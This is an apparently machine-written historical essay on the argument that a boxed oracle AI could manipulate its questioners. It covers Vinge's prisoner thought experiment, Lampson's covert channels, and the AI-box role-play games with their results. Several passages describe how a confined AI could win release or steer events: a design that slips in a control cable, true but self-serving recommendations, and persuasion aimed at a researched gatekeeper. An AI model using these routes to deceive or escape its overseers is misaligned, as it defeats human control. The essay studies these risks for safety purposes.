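# Early arguments that a boxed oracle AI could manipulate its human questioners

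## The boxed oracle and the first arguments about it, 1965 to 1993

In writing about artificial intelligence, an oracle is an AI system that affects the world only by answering questions. The idea appealed to people who expected machines to become far more intelligent than humans and wanted to benefit from their thinking without the risk of letting them act. They proposed keeping the system on an isolated computer, with no network connection or machinery to control, and letting out only its replies. Critics objected that replying is also a way of acting, because people act on the replies. From the 1960s to the early 2010s, the debate took place mostly in essays and thought experiments, since nobody had such a machine to examine.

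Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and science fiction writer, stated the objection briefly in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). He asked readers to imagine being locked in their house with only limited data access to the "masters" outside, who think a million times more slowly. He had little doubt that, over a period of years in the prisoner's time, the prisoner could come up with "helpful advice" that would "incidentally set you free". He wrote the essay for a symposium on the science that space exploration would need over the next thousand years, and was one of its four keynote speakers, according to NASA's *Vision 21* record.

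Later writers named the parts of this scene. The prisoner stands for a *superintelligence*, a mind that far outperforms humans at intellectual work. The house is the *box*, the physical and software isolation that leaves an AI no outlet except its answers. The data link is the *answer channel*, the route by which answers reach people, and its width is the amount of information it can carry. A master who talks to the prisoner and can unlock the door is a *gatekeeper*. Anyone who questions the prisoner and reads the replies is a *questioner*, whether or not they can unlock the door. Two possible bad outcomes are *escape*, in which the AI persuades people to release it or give it wider access, and *steering*, in which the AI stays in the box but uses its answers to push events where it prefers. Both are forms of what computer security specialists call *social engineering*, getting past a safeguard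 by influencing the people who run it.

### A million to one

Vinge did not work out what his million-to-one ratio means in hours and years. If the captors spend an hour in a meeting about the prisoner, the prisoner has a million hours, or about 114 years, to prepare for whatever they decide. A year of the prisoner's life takes about 32 seconds of the captors' time, since a year contains about 31.6 million seconds.

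| Time for the captors | Time for the prisoner |
|---|---|
| 1 second | 11.6 days |
| 32 seconds | 1 year |
| 1 minute | 1.9 years |
| 1 hour | 114 years |
| 1 day | 2,700 years |
| 3 weeks | 57,500 years |

The "period of years" that Vinge allowed for the escape plan is therefore very short for the captors, since ten years of planning take a little over five minutes of outside time. Vinge suggested that a mind of this kind would probably burn out after a few weeks of outside time, but it could finish its plan long before then.

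The same ratio also puts the prisoner at a disadvantage, which Vinge did not mention. If a captor needs one minute to read a message and type a reply, the prisoner waits almost two years for each reply and receives only about five during those ten years of planning. Speed gives the prisoner more time to think about its captors but no more observations of them, because those arrive at the captors' own pace. The prisoner must either work out the decisive advice largely from what it knew about people when it was locked up, or wait. An eight-hour day at one exchange a minute yields 480 replies but lasts some 900 years for the prisoner. The argument still holds, but it depends more than it first appears to on what the prisoner already understands.

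That bears on Vinge's distinction between "weak" and "strong superhumanity." Weak superhumanity is a human-equivalent mind running faster, while strong superhumanity would be a better kind of mind, though he admitted that it is hard to say precisely what that would be like. As an illustration, he doubted that running a dog's mind at very high speed for a thousand years would produce any human insight.

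The escape argument needs only weak superhumanity. Its prisoner is "yourself", no cleverer than the reader and with no advantage except time. This makes the argument hard to dismiss, because someone who finds talk of godlike intellects empty can still picture an ordinary person with a century to think about the next sentence. But the argument also assumes that the prisoner has a normal adult's understanding of what other people want, trust and overlook. Speed amplifies a competence that must already exist, so a dog locked in the house would not produce helpful advice however fast it thought. A machine that was brilliant at mathematics but obtuse about people would be closer to the dog than to the prisoner. The word "yourself" also implies a wish to escape, which human readers supply without noticing and which a machine may or may not have.

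Vinge thought most speculation about superintelligence was based on the weak model and that the strong one would be a better guide. In his later pages on strong superhumanity, however, he discusses immortality and minds that merge and copy parts of themselves, and does not return to the example of the prisoner.

A revised text of the essay words the crucial line differently. In *Technological Singularity* (1993), the prisoner comes up with "a way to escape". The symposium wording is more useful because it identifies the means. The prisoner gives the masters advice and is freed when they take it, without having to break a lock or exploit a fault in the wiring.

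### What Vinge was answering

One of the two earlier writers Vinge had in mind was I. J. Good, a British statistician who had been a wartime codebreaker alongside Alan Turing. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) described a machine good enough to design a better machine, and predicted an "explosion" after which machines would take over all the problems of science and technology. He thought this could lead to utopia or human extermination, depending on how the machines handled the matter, so the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings.

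By 1965 Good had sharpened his definition. In the passage that Vinge quoted, an ultraintelligent machine is one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Those activities include designing machines, so it could design better ones, and human intelligence would fall far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would thus be the last invention that people need ever make, but Good's condition was now that it be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He thought it more probable than not that someone would build one within the twentieth century.

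Good's condition already describes an oracle, because it relies on the machine's own advice about how to control it rather than on a lock or an off switch. This is circular. If the machine is docile, its instructions are probably sound, but people have less need of them. People need the instructions badly if the machine is not docile, but then they have no reason to trust them. Good offered no way to tell from the instructions which kind of machine had written them.

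Vinge's complaint was broader. He wrote that Good had captured the essence of the runaway but had not pursued its most disturbing consequences. He argued that people could not expect to use such a machine as a tool, any more than rabbits or chimpanzees can use people as tools.

The other writer was K. Eric Drexler, the engineer who popularised the idea of nanotechnology. Vinge reported that Drexler agreed superhuman intelligences were coming and threatened the human status quo, but thought people could constrain them with rules or confine them physically, then examine and use their results safely. Vinge called this Good's machine "with a dose of caution", and cited Drexler's 1986 book.

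Much of Vinge's picture appears in *Engines of Creation*, where Drexler compared the speeds of nerve cells and electronics. Synapses respond in thousandths of a second, and experimental electronic switches were a hundred million times faster. Nerve signals travel at under a hundred metres a second, and electronic signals travel a million times faster. From this he made what he called a crude estimate that brainlike electronic devices would work about a million times faster than brains, the ratio Vinge gave his prisoner. Drexler imagined the hardware as a block of sapphire the size of a coffee mug, drawing fifteen megawatts and shedding its heat into three tons of boiling water a minute. It would do as much design work every ten seconds as a human engineer does in a year.

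Drexler's sapphire block was not in a box, however. Optical fibres with the capacity of a million television channels linked it to other AI systems, engineering simulators and assemblers, the hypothetical machines that would build objects molecule by molecule. He suggested the name "genie machine" for a system that had both technical skill and the social ability to understand human wishes, and that controlled energy, materials and assemblers. It would produce whatever people asked for. Restricting a genie to conversation would make it an oracle.

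The enclosure that Drexler described in most detail was for assemblers. The Foresight Institute's text of *Unbounding the Future*, a later book he wrote with Chris Peterson and Gayle Pergamit, restates the plan. In a sealed assembler laboratory, a researcher could build anything, including something deliberately dangerous, and could get nothing out of the sealed space "except for information". This is a sensible precaution against runaway molecular machinery, because a description of a dangerous replicator is far less dangerous than the replicator. In Vinge's summary, the same pattern covers minds. But a thinking machine's whole output is information, so the seal would let through everything an oracle would use to influence anybody.

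Drexler took that influence seriously. He warned that social AI systems could pose a grave threat, and pointed to the damage that terrorists and demagogues do with merely human intelligence. Demagogues work through words, so the comparison already implies a worry about persuasion. He also treated technical AI and social AI as separate achievements, which allows for a machine that can design engines without knowing how to influence people. He saw sealed laboratories as a way to gain time, which the democracies would use to develop defensive systems and trustworthy institutions, with checks and balances and better ways to judge technical facts. He expected erratic people of limited competence to form competent institutions, much as they had for the Moon landings. Vinge's thought experiment includes masters who think slowly, but no such institutions.

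Slowness alone might not defeat an institution that examined results as Drexler wanted. A committee that takes a month to study one page of advice gives the AI the equivalent of some 80,000 years to think, but the AI cannot hurry the committee or alter the page in the meantime. How much the month of study helps depends on what the AI was asked. If the question was which two primes multiply to a given number, a clerk can check the answer with a pocket calculator, however cunning the AI is. If the question was how to prevent a war, the committee may still be unable to say after a month whether the advice is good or whom it would benefit.

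Vinge considered building rules into the machine's mind, on the model of Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. He argued that rules strict enough to be safe would make the machine clearly less able than unrestricted versions, and that human competition would favour the more dangerous models. The same reasoning applies to a committee that spends a month reviewing every page of the machine's advice, because a rival who reads the advice and acts on it the same afternoon will usually be ahead. This argument concerns people and markets and requires no assumption about the machine, which arguably makes it the stronger half of his case against confinement.

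### From leaking programs to persuadable people

Computer scientists already had a confinement problem of their own, and comparing the two shows what was new in Vinge's. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) considered a customer who runs somebody else's program, the "service", on private data, as when a tax program sees the customer's income. The customer wants the program's output but also wants to be sure the program passes nothing to its owner. Lampson's confinement problem is to run an arbitrary program so that it cannot transmit information to any program except its caller.

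Lampson found a surprising number of ways for the service to leak information. It can write to a file that its owner later reads, or send the owner a message. It can encode data in the bill, since the owner must get a copy. It can also vary how much it computes and how often it uses the disk, creating a pattern that another program can detect by watching the machine's performance. Lampson called routes of this last kind covert channels, because nobody intended them to carry information. They are noisy and perhaps very slow, but codes from information theory can get a message through as long as the service has any effect on the machine's performance.

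Forbidding the program to call any other program would confine it, but Lampson judged this total isolation quite impractical. He proposed instead that the caller dictate everything the program puts into the legitimate and covert channels, with the supervisor (the part of the system that runs other programs) enforcing the caller's specification. Where enforcement would take too many resources, the customer can accept some leakage and limit how much information the channel can carry. A suitably restricted bill, for instance, carries only a few bits or tens of bits.

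Several of these ideas apply directly to oracles. One is limiting the capacity of a channel, which Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom took up in their 2012 paper on oracle AI. Another is Lampson's requirement that a confined program keep no memory between calls, which would prevent a manipulator from building on earlier conversations.

Lampson's central assumption is that output to the caller needs no guarding, because the caller is the person whom confinement protects. This assumption fails for an oracle, whose output to the caller is the dangerous channel. Nor can the caller dictate that output, since a caller who could specify the answer in advance would have no reason to ask. Lampson also required that any untrusted program called by a confined program be confined itself. Applied to an oracle with a human reader, this rule has the odd implication that the reader must be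 confined too, unless the reader is proof against manipulation.

Lampson also noticed that a service could injure its customer by not performing as advertised. He set this problem aside because he saw no general technical solution short of certifying the program, and he observed that the cheated customer would at least have the incorrect outputs as evidence. Manipulation is a problem of this kind, but it need not leave such evidence. An oracle can manipulate a reader by choosing, from many entirely true answers, one that will have a particular effect, and a reader who later checks that answer will find no error.

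### The argument in six premises

Put together, the case that a boxed oracle could manipulate its questioners rests on six premises.

1. Motive: the system favours some outcomes over others, or behaves as though it does, and manipulating people would help to bring those outcomes about.
2. Insight into people: it can predict how its readers will respond to different answers.
3. Persuasive power: some answer that fits through the answer channel would move those readers to do what they would not otherwise have done, and the system can find it.
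4. The reader's power to act: at least one reader is in a position to do the thing that the system prefers.
5. Unchecked answers: nobody catches the manipulative answer before someone acts on it.
6. Confinement: the box works, so that answers are the only means the system has of affecting the world.

Vinge supplies all six premises in two sentences, mostly by stipulation. The word "yourself" gives the prisoner motive and insight, and the extra years give it persuasive power. The masters hold the keys and apparently accept the advice without checking it, and Vinge assumes that the house is secure. Drexler's proposal to examine results contradicts the fifth premise, and his purely technical AI would lack the insight required by the second. Good's condition that the machine be docile contradicts the first, although docility is easier to stipulate than to verify.

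If any of the other five fails, the danger from manipulation shrinks or disappears. But if confinement fails, the system can act for itself and has less need to persuade anyone, so the world may be no safer, and the question of what the system could do through answers alone matters less. Critics of the oracle assumed a perfect box for the sake of argument, to show that even this would not be enough.

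### Two outcomes, two kinds of reader

The fourth premise means something different for each of the two outcomes. Escape requires a gatekeeper, a reader who can release the system. There may be very few gatekeepers, and their employer can select them, train them, pair them up so that neither can act alone, and warn them that the system may try to talk its way out. The system then has to persuade someone who is determined not to release it. The AI-box experiments, role-play games that began in 2002, put a player in the gatekeeper's position.

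An oracle can steer events through anyone who acts on its answers, which includes everyone who consults it for a practical purpose. Suppose a health ministry asks a boxed system which of three vaccine designs to fund, and all three would work. The system recommends the design whose manufacture requires a large new computing centre, because more computing capacity suits its aims. The minister has no power to release the system, and the system has not lied or asked the minister to break a rule. It only has to tip a choice among options the minister already finds acceptable, which takes much less persuasion than getting a resolute gatekeeper to release it. The manipulation is also harder to catch, because an auditor who tests the vaccine will find that it works.

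Precautions against escape therefore do little to stop an oracle from steering its questioners. A ministry could seal the box permanently and dismiss every gatekeeper, and it would still receive the oracle's recommendation. The ministry could take away its questioners' power to act only by forbidding them to use the answers, which would leave no reason to build the oracle.

Vinge's word "incidentally" suggests a case in which the two outcomes coincide. The masters in his story could free the prisoner without deciding to. They might ask the prisoner for a cheaper way to cool the building, receive an excellent design, and install it, including the control cable it requires between the house and the pumps outside. Even a gatekeeper who had spent years preparing to refuse a plea for release might well accept the cable, because the prisoner never asked to be released.

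## 2002 to 2024: the AI-box role-play experiments

Readers of Vinge could object that the masters in his story were careless, and that a person who had resolved beforehand to keep an AI confined would do so. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small non-profit now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), often heard this objection. In 2002 he offered to test it with a game. He would play a boxed AI, the doubter would play the gatekeeper, and the two would talk by text for at least two hours. If the doubter had not released him by the end, Yudkowsky would pay ten dollars.

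### A claim about all possible words

In *AI-Box Experiments*, Yudkowsky (2002) presented the dispute as a conversation that he expected his readers to recognise. One speaker wants to keep the AI in sealed hardware, with a single channel to its programmers, until they are convinced that it is safe. The other replies that a transhuman AI, which thinks faster and better than a human, would make the programmers want to release it. The first speaker sees no chance of that, because he can always say no and cannot imagine anything that even a transhuman could say to change his mind.

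In his last step, he infers what is possible from what he can imagine, which Yudkowsky thought was a mistake. Someone who cannot think of an argument that would move them has only failed to find one so far. The claim also covers every possible message, so a single message that works refutes it, even if the sender is not superhuman. If a person of ordinary ability can talk a determined gatekeeper into a release in one evening, a mind that is better at the task can presumably do it too. A human player's failure proves much less, because anyone who believes in superhuman persuasion can reply that the player was merely human.

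Replying to a sceptic the next day, Yudkowsky (2002) wrote in *Re: AI-Box Experiments* that his targets were people who planned to build an AI and keep it boxed until it convinced them that it was "Friendly", meaning that its goals were good for humanity. Under that plan, the gatekeeper must be willing to release an AI that proves to be Friendly. Someone who will refuse whatever the AI says is safe from persuasion but cannot carry out the plan, because no evidence would ever lead to a release. A project that wanted only answers, and never meant to release anything, would not have this difficulty. The game is therefore a better test of the plan to release a Friendly AI than of a permanent box.

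### The rules and whom they favour

Yudkowsky wrote down the protocol only after playing two games. Those games had no agreed rules except secrecy and the two-hour minimum, although he says he voluntarily followed the restrictions the protocol later placed on the AI player. He wished he had thought to specify the gatekeeper's rules earlier.

The gatekeeper must talk with the AI player for the whole of the agreed minimum time and may not ignore the conversation. The AI player cannot lose before then except by conceding, and can continue afterwards for as long as the gatekeeper stays. The gatekeeper also may not arrange for the AI's hardware to be destroyed as soon as it argues for its freedom. These rules help the AI player, since the builders of a real box could install such a tripwire and a real gatekeeper could leave. But two hours is much shorter than the years a real gatekeeper might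 serve, and the person playing the AI has none of the extra thinking time that Vinge gave his prisoner.

The AI wins only if the gatekeeper deliberately and voluntarily releases it. Tricking the gatekeeper into typing "You are out" in answer to some other question does not count. The AI also doesn't win if the gatekeeper accepts a blueprint for a nanomanufacturing device or allows it supposedly "input-only" internet access that can send arbitrary requests. This rule strongly favours the gatekeeper, because a real AI could obviously use either to escape. It also excludes steering and accidental release, such as through the cooling system whose design includes a control cable.

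The AI player may offer the gatekeeper anything within the story, but may not offer a hundred dollars outside it or hire thugs. This also makes the gatekeeper's task easier than in a real case, where the AI might be able to keep its promises and carry out its threats. Within those limits, the AI player may lie and manipulate without the ethical restraints that usually govern an argument. The gatekeeper may resist with logic, illogic or flat refusal, and may drop out of character. Perhaps the greatest advantage the rules leave either player is the gatekeeper's knowledge that nobody dangerous is in the box. A real gatekeeper could also refuse, but would not have that reassurance.

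One gatekeeper has sole authority to release the AI, as well as the physical ability to do so. The gatekeeper may not consult real friends during the game or insist that the AI address a committee, even an imaginary one. This favours the AI player, since a real project could require several signatures. But Yudkowsky also left out a weakness that would help a real AI. If security were lax enough, it could look for a night janitor with a mobile phone.

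Of all the rules, those on evidence favour the AI player most. If the gatekeeper demands a cure for cancer, the AI player can type that here is the cure, and the game assumes that it works. If the gatekeeper wants a week to think, the AI player can announce that a week has passed. The AI player also supplies the result of every test, decides what the gatekeeper sees on examining the source code, and may write the history of how the AI came to exist. Yudkowsky's reason was that a sufficiently advanced AI could rewrite its code and disguise its thoughts. That is reasonable for source code but less convincing for a cure, because patients given a false one would keep dying whatever the AI reported. The rule amounts to assuming the fifth of the six premises, that nobody checks the answers in time. In return, the gatekeeper may ignore all this evidence and refuse to release the AI however it was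 built.

The gatekeeper has the final say in disputes about the protocol and must personally announce a release. Afterwards, both players must keep everything except the outcome secret unless they both agree to disclose more. Michael Wiik, the sceptic on the mailing list, had asked what would happen if the AI player lied, even when promising to follow the rules. Yudkowsky answered that the AI player could not break the rules without the gatekeeper's consent, and that getting this consent would itself be informative. He did not claim that the contest was balanced. The players were trying to resolve a disputed question, and he considered it a legitimate answer if one of them had no chance.

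### Who released whom

Nathan Russell and David McFadzean, the first two gatekeepers, both released Yudkowsky. The game with McFadzean ran past the minimum time, and Yudkowsky told Hal Finney, a cryptographer on the mailing list, that it had lasted about four hours. People then began to offer Yudkowsky much larger sums, up to $5,000, if he could persuade them to release him. He accepted three of these challenges after checking that the challengers could afford to lose the money. He won the first and lost the next two, then stopped because he did not like the person he became when he started to lose.

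| Date | AI player | Gatekeeper | Money at stake | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2002 | Yudkowsky | Nathan Russell | $10 to the gatekeeper for holding out | Released |
| July 2002 | Yudkowsky | David McFadzean | $20 to the gatekeeper for holding out | Released |
| By 2008 | Yudkowsky | Carl Shulman | Much higher stakes | Released |
| By 2008 | Yudkowsky | Russell Wallace | Much higher stakes | Held |
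| By 2008 | Yudkowsky | D. Alex | Much higher stakes | Held |
| 2002 | Justin Corwin | 26 people he approached | Unknown | Many releases, but not in every game |
| January 2013 | Tuxedage | Leotal | Unknown | Held |
| September 2013 | Fjoelsvider | Tuxedage | None reported | Held; the AI player conceded |
| September 2013 | Tuxedage | SoundLogic | $20 to play, $40 on release | Released |
| September 2013 | Tuxedage | Alexei | $300 to play, $750 on release | Held |
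| September 2013 | Tuxedage | Anonymous | $300 to play, $750 on release | Held |
| Late 2013 | Tuxedage | Anonymous | Unknown | Released |
| 2024 | Ra | Datawitch | None | Released |

Corwin's series is by far the largest and the least documented. *AI Boxing (Containment)*, a reference page on LessWrong, the forum that Yudkowsky founded, gives the number of games and reports that Corwin set no time limit. It combines his results with Yudkowsky's, reporting that the AI was released on many but not all occasions, and doesn't give a separate count of releases for Corwin.

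The 2013 games come from a LessWrong member who writes as Tuxedage. He lost as the AI in January. In September, *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)* reported two victories, one as the gatekeeper and one as the AI. As the gatekeeper, he set out to persuade the AI player to stay in the box, and his opponent conceded after an hour and twenty minutes. When he played the AI, SoundLogic, an experienced gatekeeper who had won all his earlier games, released him. Tuxedage then lost twice as the AI and later won once more. He gave his final record as three wins and three losses, which matches the games in the table only if it includes his win as gatekeeper. As the AI, he was released in two of five games.

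Datawitch (2024), in *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*, described a game against a housemate called Ra. They played by text from separate rooms for about four hours, well past the two-hour limit. Datawitch had at first dismissed the challenge as a waste of time because the outcome seemed certain, and afterwards compared the game to a social marathon.

### Three releases in five games

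The first two results impressed Finney. Yudkowsky called them "strictly anecdotal evidence" and left his readers to decide whether anecdotal evidence is better than none. His five games are too few to estimate precisely how often such attempts succeed. If every game has the same chance of ending in release and no game affects another, three releases in five are compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a true rate anywhere from 14.7% to 94.7%. At the lowest of these rates, three or more releases in five games would happen only one time in forty, and three or fewer would be equally rare at the highest.

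If Tuxedage's five games as the AI player are included, the AI was released in five of ten games, and the range narrows only to between 19% and 81%. The assumptions behind the range are also doubtful, because two different people played the AI, the stakes and rules changed between games, and Yudkowsky stopped after two losses in a row instead of playing a number of games fixed in advance.

A single genuine release by a truly resolved gatekeeper would be enough to refute the claim Yudkowsky was targeting, that no words could move such a person. But the release rate matters a great deal to anyone who wants to build a box. If each day's conversation carried an independent 1% chance of release, the chance of at least one release within a year would be about 97%. Real conversations would not be independent, because gatekeepers learn and employers can replace them, while the AI learns about those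 who stay. Still, a rate far too low to detect in a handful of games could be disastrous over a long confinement.

Players were poor judges of their own chances. SoundLogic first gave Tuxedage a 1% chance, raised it to 10% after hearing about his earlier games, and then lost. Tuxedage gave himself 90% against Alexei and 85% against the anonymous gatekeeper, and lost to both. If those estimates had been right, the chance of losing both games was only about one in seventy. Alexei had put his own chance of losing at 2%. Although he won, he concluded that being unable to think of a persuasive argument is a terrible way to estimate how persuadable one is. This was Yudkowsky's original point, and it is probably more convincing coming from Alexei because he had no defeat to explain.

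### Preparation, absorption and second thoughts

Yudkowsky has said only that there was no clever special trick and that he "did it the hard way". Tuxedage described his methods in general terms. Before playing SoundLogic, he studied his opponent's views and personality and prepared several times more material than he could use in the time available. He tried to keep SoundLogic absorbed in the story and leave him little time to reflect, and he thought emotional involvement was more effective than logic. He said that a high proportion of his arguments were specific to SoundLogic.

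A boxed AI would need similar knowledge of its gatekeeper, which is the second of the six premises. Tuxedage could research the gatekeeper before the game, whereas a real AI might have only the information its keepers had given it. Datawitch didn't think this was a great obstacle, because although Ra knew the gatekeeper well, so would an AI that had read years of the gatekeeper's private messages. Whether an AI would have such messages depends on how its builders train it and what they let it read, so its success would depend partly on the box and not only on its talent for persuasion.

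Knowledge also helped the anonymous gatekeeper of September 2013, who had read Tuxedage's accounts of his method, recognised what he was doing just in time and used deception against him. Tuxedage believed that publishing so many hints had lost him the game, and the gatekeeper agreed that Tuxedage could have won otherwise. This one case suggests that people can learn to resist an approach once they know roughly how it works. It would be harder to train people to resist an AI that could keep inventing new approaches.

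SoundLogic's later change of mind may be the most useful observation in the series. When another forum member asked whether he still endorsed the release, he was not sure at first, but after a fair bit of thought he wrote in Tuxedage's discussion thread that he did not. He suggested that the game had put him into a "phase" of wanting to let the AI out. An AI can therefore escape without convincing the gatekeeper for long, if the gatekeeper can act during the phase and cannot undo the act. A compulsory delay between deciding to open the box and opening it might have been enough to prevent this escape, since the gatekeeper would eat, sleep and talk to other people in the meantime. The protocol rules out that remedy because it lets the AI player skip any waiting period in a sentence.

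### Whether the gatekeepers had enough to lose

Finney raised the most serious doubt within days of the second game. The gatekeepers had said they were firmly committed to keeping the AI in the box, but he wondered why they wanted to, and what they thought would happen if they changed their minds. He proposed a public conversation before each game, in which other people could question the gatekeeper and suggest reasons for refusing to release the AI. Readers could then judge the gatekeeper's commitment, and a later change of mind would be more impressive. Yudkowsky called the idea very interesting and promised to suggest it next time.

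Carl Shulman, an AI risk researcher, later took the doubt further, saying that Yudkowsky could not win against anyone with a meaningful motive outside the game, whether money or status. Shulman was the only gatekeeper who released Yudkowsky in the three games for larger sums, but he explained that he had intended to be indifferent to the money because he wanted to see the methods. He thought Yudkowsky had become overconfident after beating him, and said he would bet against Yudkowsky in any random high-stakes game.

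The results fit this view. If Shulman counts as a player without a real stake, all three gatekeepers with little to lose released Yudkowsky, and the two with a lot to lose did not. But if stakes made no difference, a split this clean would still happen by chance one time in ten, and the split depends on Shulman's later account of his state of mind. Tuxedage's games point the same way. SoundLogic lost $40, while the two gatekeepers who would have lost $750 held out. However, Alexei had also obtained a rule change that let him, rather than the AI player, decide the facts of the imaginary world. He believed he would have lost without it, so it is unclear whether the money or the rule made the difference.

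Some forum members replied that a game without stakes is more realistic. They argued that a gatekeeper may become sincerely convinced, in the story, that releasing the AI would be best for the world, and with no money involved can act on that conviction as a real gatekeeper might. A bet adds a reason to refuse that has nothing to do with the merits of the case. This is a good point about the gatekeeper's role, but real gatekeepers would also have personal reasons to refuse, including fear of prison and death. They might also have strong reasons to agree, for example if a child was dying of a disease that the AI offered to cure. The game removes both the fear and the temptation, and nobody knows which would influence a real gatekeeper more.

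Datawitch's game does not address Shulman's point, because the players staked no money. The gatekeeper was a well-paid software engineer who would not have cared about losing $20, and Ra, who was not well paid, would have struggled to stake a sum large enough to matter to the gatekeeper. Both had still agreed to take the game seriously. In the discussion that followed, one reader offered to play gatekeeper and risk at least $10,000 against an AI player's $1,000, up to a maximum of $100,000 against $10,000. At those odds, an AI player with more than about a 9% chance of winning would make money on average. The reader predicted that nobody would accept.

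### Players who chose to play

Yudkowsky's policy was to play only against people who advocated boxing and said they could not imagine how even a transhuman AI would persuade them. This suited his aim of refuting them, but it made his opponents unusual. *What The Lord of the Rings Teaches Us About AI Alignment* (2023) argues that such people are the wrong ones to guard an AI because they have thought at length about strange scenarios and are unusually willing to change their minds in response to an argument. It recommends guards with a simple, sincerely held morality who do not dwell on their beliefs, like the hobbits who resist the Ring in Tolkien's story.

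Corwin's games could in principle show how much this matters, because he sought out gatekeepers instead of waiting for volunteers. A forum member who warned that his memory was extremely fallible recalled a series that seems to be Corwin's, in which most players came from outside LessWrong. He remembered everyone releasing the AI except a fundamentalist Christian woman, who thought artificial intelligence immoral and would not discuss it past a certain point. This account is second-hand and no outsider saw the games, so it is too weak to establish that ordinary people are not much safer as gatekeepers than enthusiasts, or to support the essay's recommendation of guards like this woman.

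Selection also affects which games people hear about. A reader of Datawitch's report had won as the gatekeeper but never written it up because the result seemed predictable. The reader asked how many others had done the same. If 60 pairs of friends played and the rate of release was 5%, about three games would end in release, and those three would make better stories than the other 57. Yudkowsky disclosed his own two losses and recommended that players announce each game and its stake in advance, which would solve the problem. Datawitch and Ra had only told a few friends and agreed to post about the game afterwards.

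### Results without transcripts

The protocol gives two reasons for secrecy. Players can use embarrassing tactics, or be embarrassingly stubborn, without worrying about what others will think. And when a gatekeeper does release the AI, sceptics cannot read the transcript and say that they would not have fallen for it. The second reason has some merit, because Tuxedage's arguments were mostly specific to his opponent. A reader might find an argument feeble, but the AI player would have used a different one on that reader.

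As a result, outsiders cannot tell how a release came about. The gatekeeper may have taken a bribe, or agreed to *say* that a release had occurred so that people would take the dangers of AI more seriously. Yudkowsky denied bribing anyone or otherwise violating the spirit of the game. His losses are some evidence that he was sincere, because someone who had won by collusion would have had little reason to accept expensive games against people he could not beat. They do not rule out that a sympathetic gatekeeper was willing to lose.

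Tuxedage's partial remedy was to have a third party read the log. His January gatekeeper read the log of the game with SoundLogic, Alexei read that of the next anonymous game, and each confirmed that the players had kept to the rules. A reader of the 2024 report proposed a more exact check, in which a trusted person would read the conversation and publish only the answers to a few questions, such as whether the AI player had offered a real bribe or whether the gatekeeper had conceded in order to publicise AI safety. This would preserve privacy and answer the main suspicions, but it would not show how determined the gatekeeper was, since judging that depends on the tone and course of the whole conversation.

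Datawitch defended secrecy by saying that the conversation would have gone differently if it were going to be published, because it contained things the gatekeeper would not want on a public forum. Another participant added that a gatekeeper who expected publication would have a huge incentive to hold out, to avoid becoming known as the person who let the AI out. This defence considerably supports Shulman's position, because if the prospect of embarrassment would change the outcome, the outcome depends on motives outside the game, and a real gatekeeper would face far worse disgrace.

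### Prisons

Anders Sandberg, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, compared the boxed AI to real prisoners, few of whom talk their way out despite talking to their guards every day. He credited the comparison to a colleague and posted it under the name Arenamontanus in *The AI Box Experiment*, a discussion that Byzantine Laser opened on the forum of a science fiction role-playing game. Sandberg argued that a prisoner must overcome a system, not just one guard. The system punishes disloyal jailers and has people check each other's decisions, so individually weak humans can be much harder to persuade together. He did not think this would necessarily be enough against a superhuman AI, and he later warned that badly organised groups can be very stupid.

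Other participants based designs on the comparison. Byzantine Laser suggested that people who had little or no contact with the AI should control the computers, especially their outside links. Another participant noted that prison psychologists talk to inmates all the time but never hold the keys to the cells. Under the protocol, the person who talks to the AI can also release it.

If release requires three gatekeepers to agree, and the AI has an independent 15% chance of persuading each of them, it succeeds about once in 300 attempts. If the chance is 95%, it succeeds 86% of the time. The 15% and 95% figures are roughly the ends of the range from Yudkowsky's five games, so his results don't show whether a committee would provide nearly perfect protection or nearly none. Assuming independence also favors the committee, because a gatekeeper who has already been persuaded can help to persuade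 the others.

Defenders of the game replied that a human prisoner has little to offer. A guard who opens a cell will almost certainly be punished, and the prisoner must then spend a lifetime in hiding, while an AI might offer a cure for death or a share in its future power. Critics answered that a person who released a dangerous AI could expect arrest too, but in the game the AI player may invent a history without such punishment. The comparison with guards also fits only one of the two jobs a gatekeeper might have. A gatekeeper who must decide whether an AI has become safe is more like a parole board, and another participant in the forum discussion pointed out that parole boards sometimes release people who have not reformed.

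Sandberg pointed out that the AI could still steer people even if the person talking to it had no power to release it, since somebody might run a program for it on a connected computer or follow its advice. He suggested sending its answers to someone other than the person who asked the questions. This would widen the loop of control and at least make it harder for the AI to build a relationship with one reader.

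He also thought researchers should run the experiment properly, include a version in which a group guards the box, and publish the results with transcripts. He knew some of the people involved and believed they were sincere, but academics could cite the existing games only as anecdotes. Few specialists wanted to spend the time, he said, because they were already convinced. The emotional strain is another obstacle, since an ethics committee would ask why Tuxedage spent nearly as long making sure that SoundLogic was all right as he had spent playing against him.

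### The claim that falls and the cases left out

If the gatekeepers who released the AI were telling the truth, they have refuted the claim that a determined person can always refuse, at least when that person is a curious volunteer with little to lose. People have good reason to doubt that claim about themselves. Shulman accepted that the chats showed something, but he still advocated boxing after letting the AI out, and saw no inconsistency. He thought that boxes would work better with AIs only modestly beyond human ability, and that other precautions could make an escape attempt less likely. The releases do not contradict him, because the game never included those precautions.

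The game is a narrow test even of persuasive power. It cannot separate the effect of the words from a gatekeeper's willingness to play along. That would take a comparison group and many participants, as in the randomised trials of persuasion that researchers have since run. The game also doesn't test whether a real AI would want to leave. The rules give the human playing the AI the goal of getting out, so the game assumes a motive to escape, as Vinge did when he wrote "yourself".

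Yudkowsky listed several variants, but said he did not have time for anything so complicated and that anyone who wanted to test them would have to do so without his help. In one, a committee guards the box and the AI can speak secretly to each member. In another, the AI also wins if it tricks the gatekeeper into accepting a Trojan horse, and a third person reads the conversation to decide whether that has happened. The Trojan horse version comes closest to the danger of a working oracle, whose readers want its answers and mean to use them. It would also be much harder to judge, since the third person would have to recognise a Trojan horse that the gatekeeper had missed.

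## 2008 to 2010: how a confined mind might move its reader

The players of the AI-box games kept their conversations secret, so the games show that some gatekeepers let the AI out, but not what an AI would say to persuade them. Between 2008 and 2010, Yudkowsky and others in the same circle published stories and thought experiments that laid out possible approaches step by step. An AI might infer what its keepers are like from very little evidence, give them something useful, appeal to their conscience, or threaten them.

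### Half a megabyte every ten years

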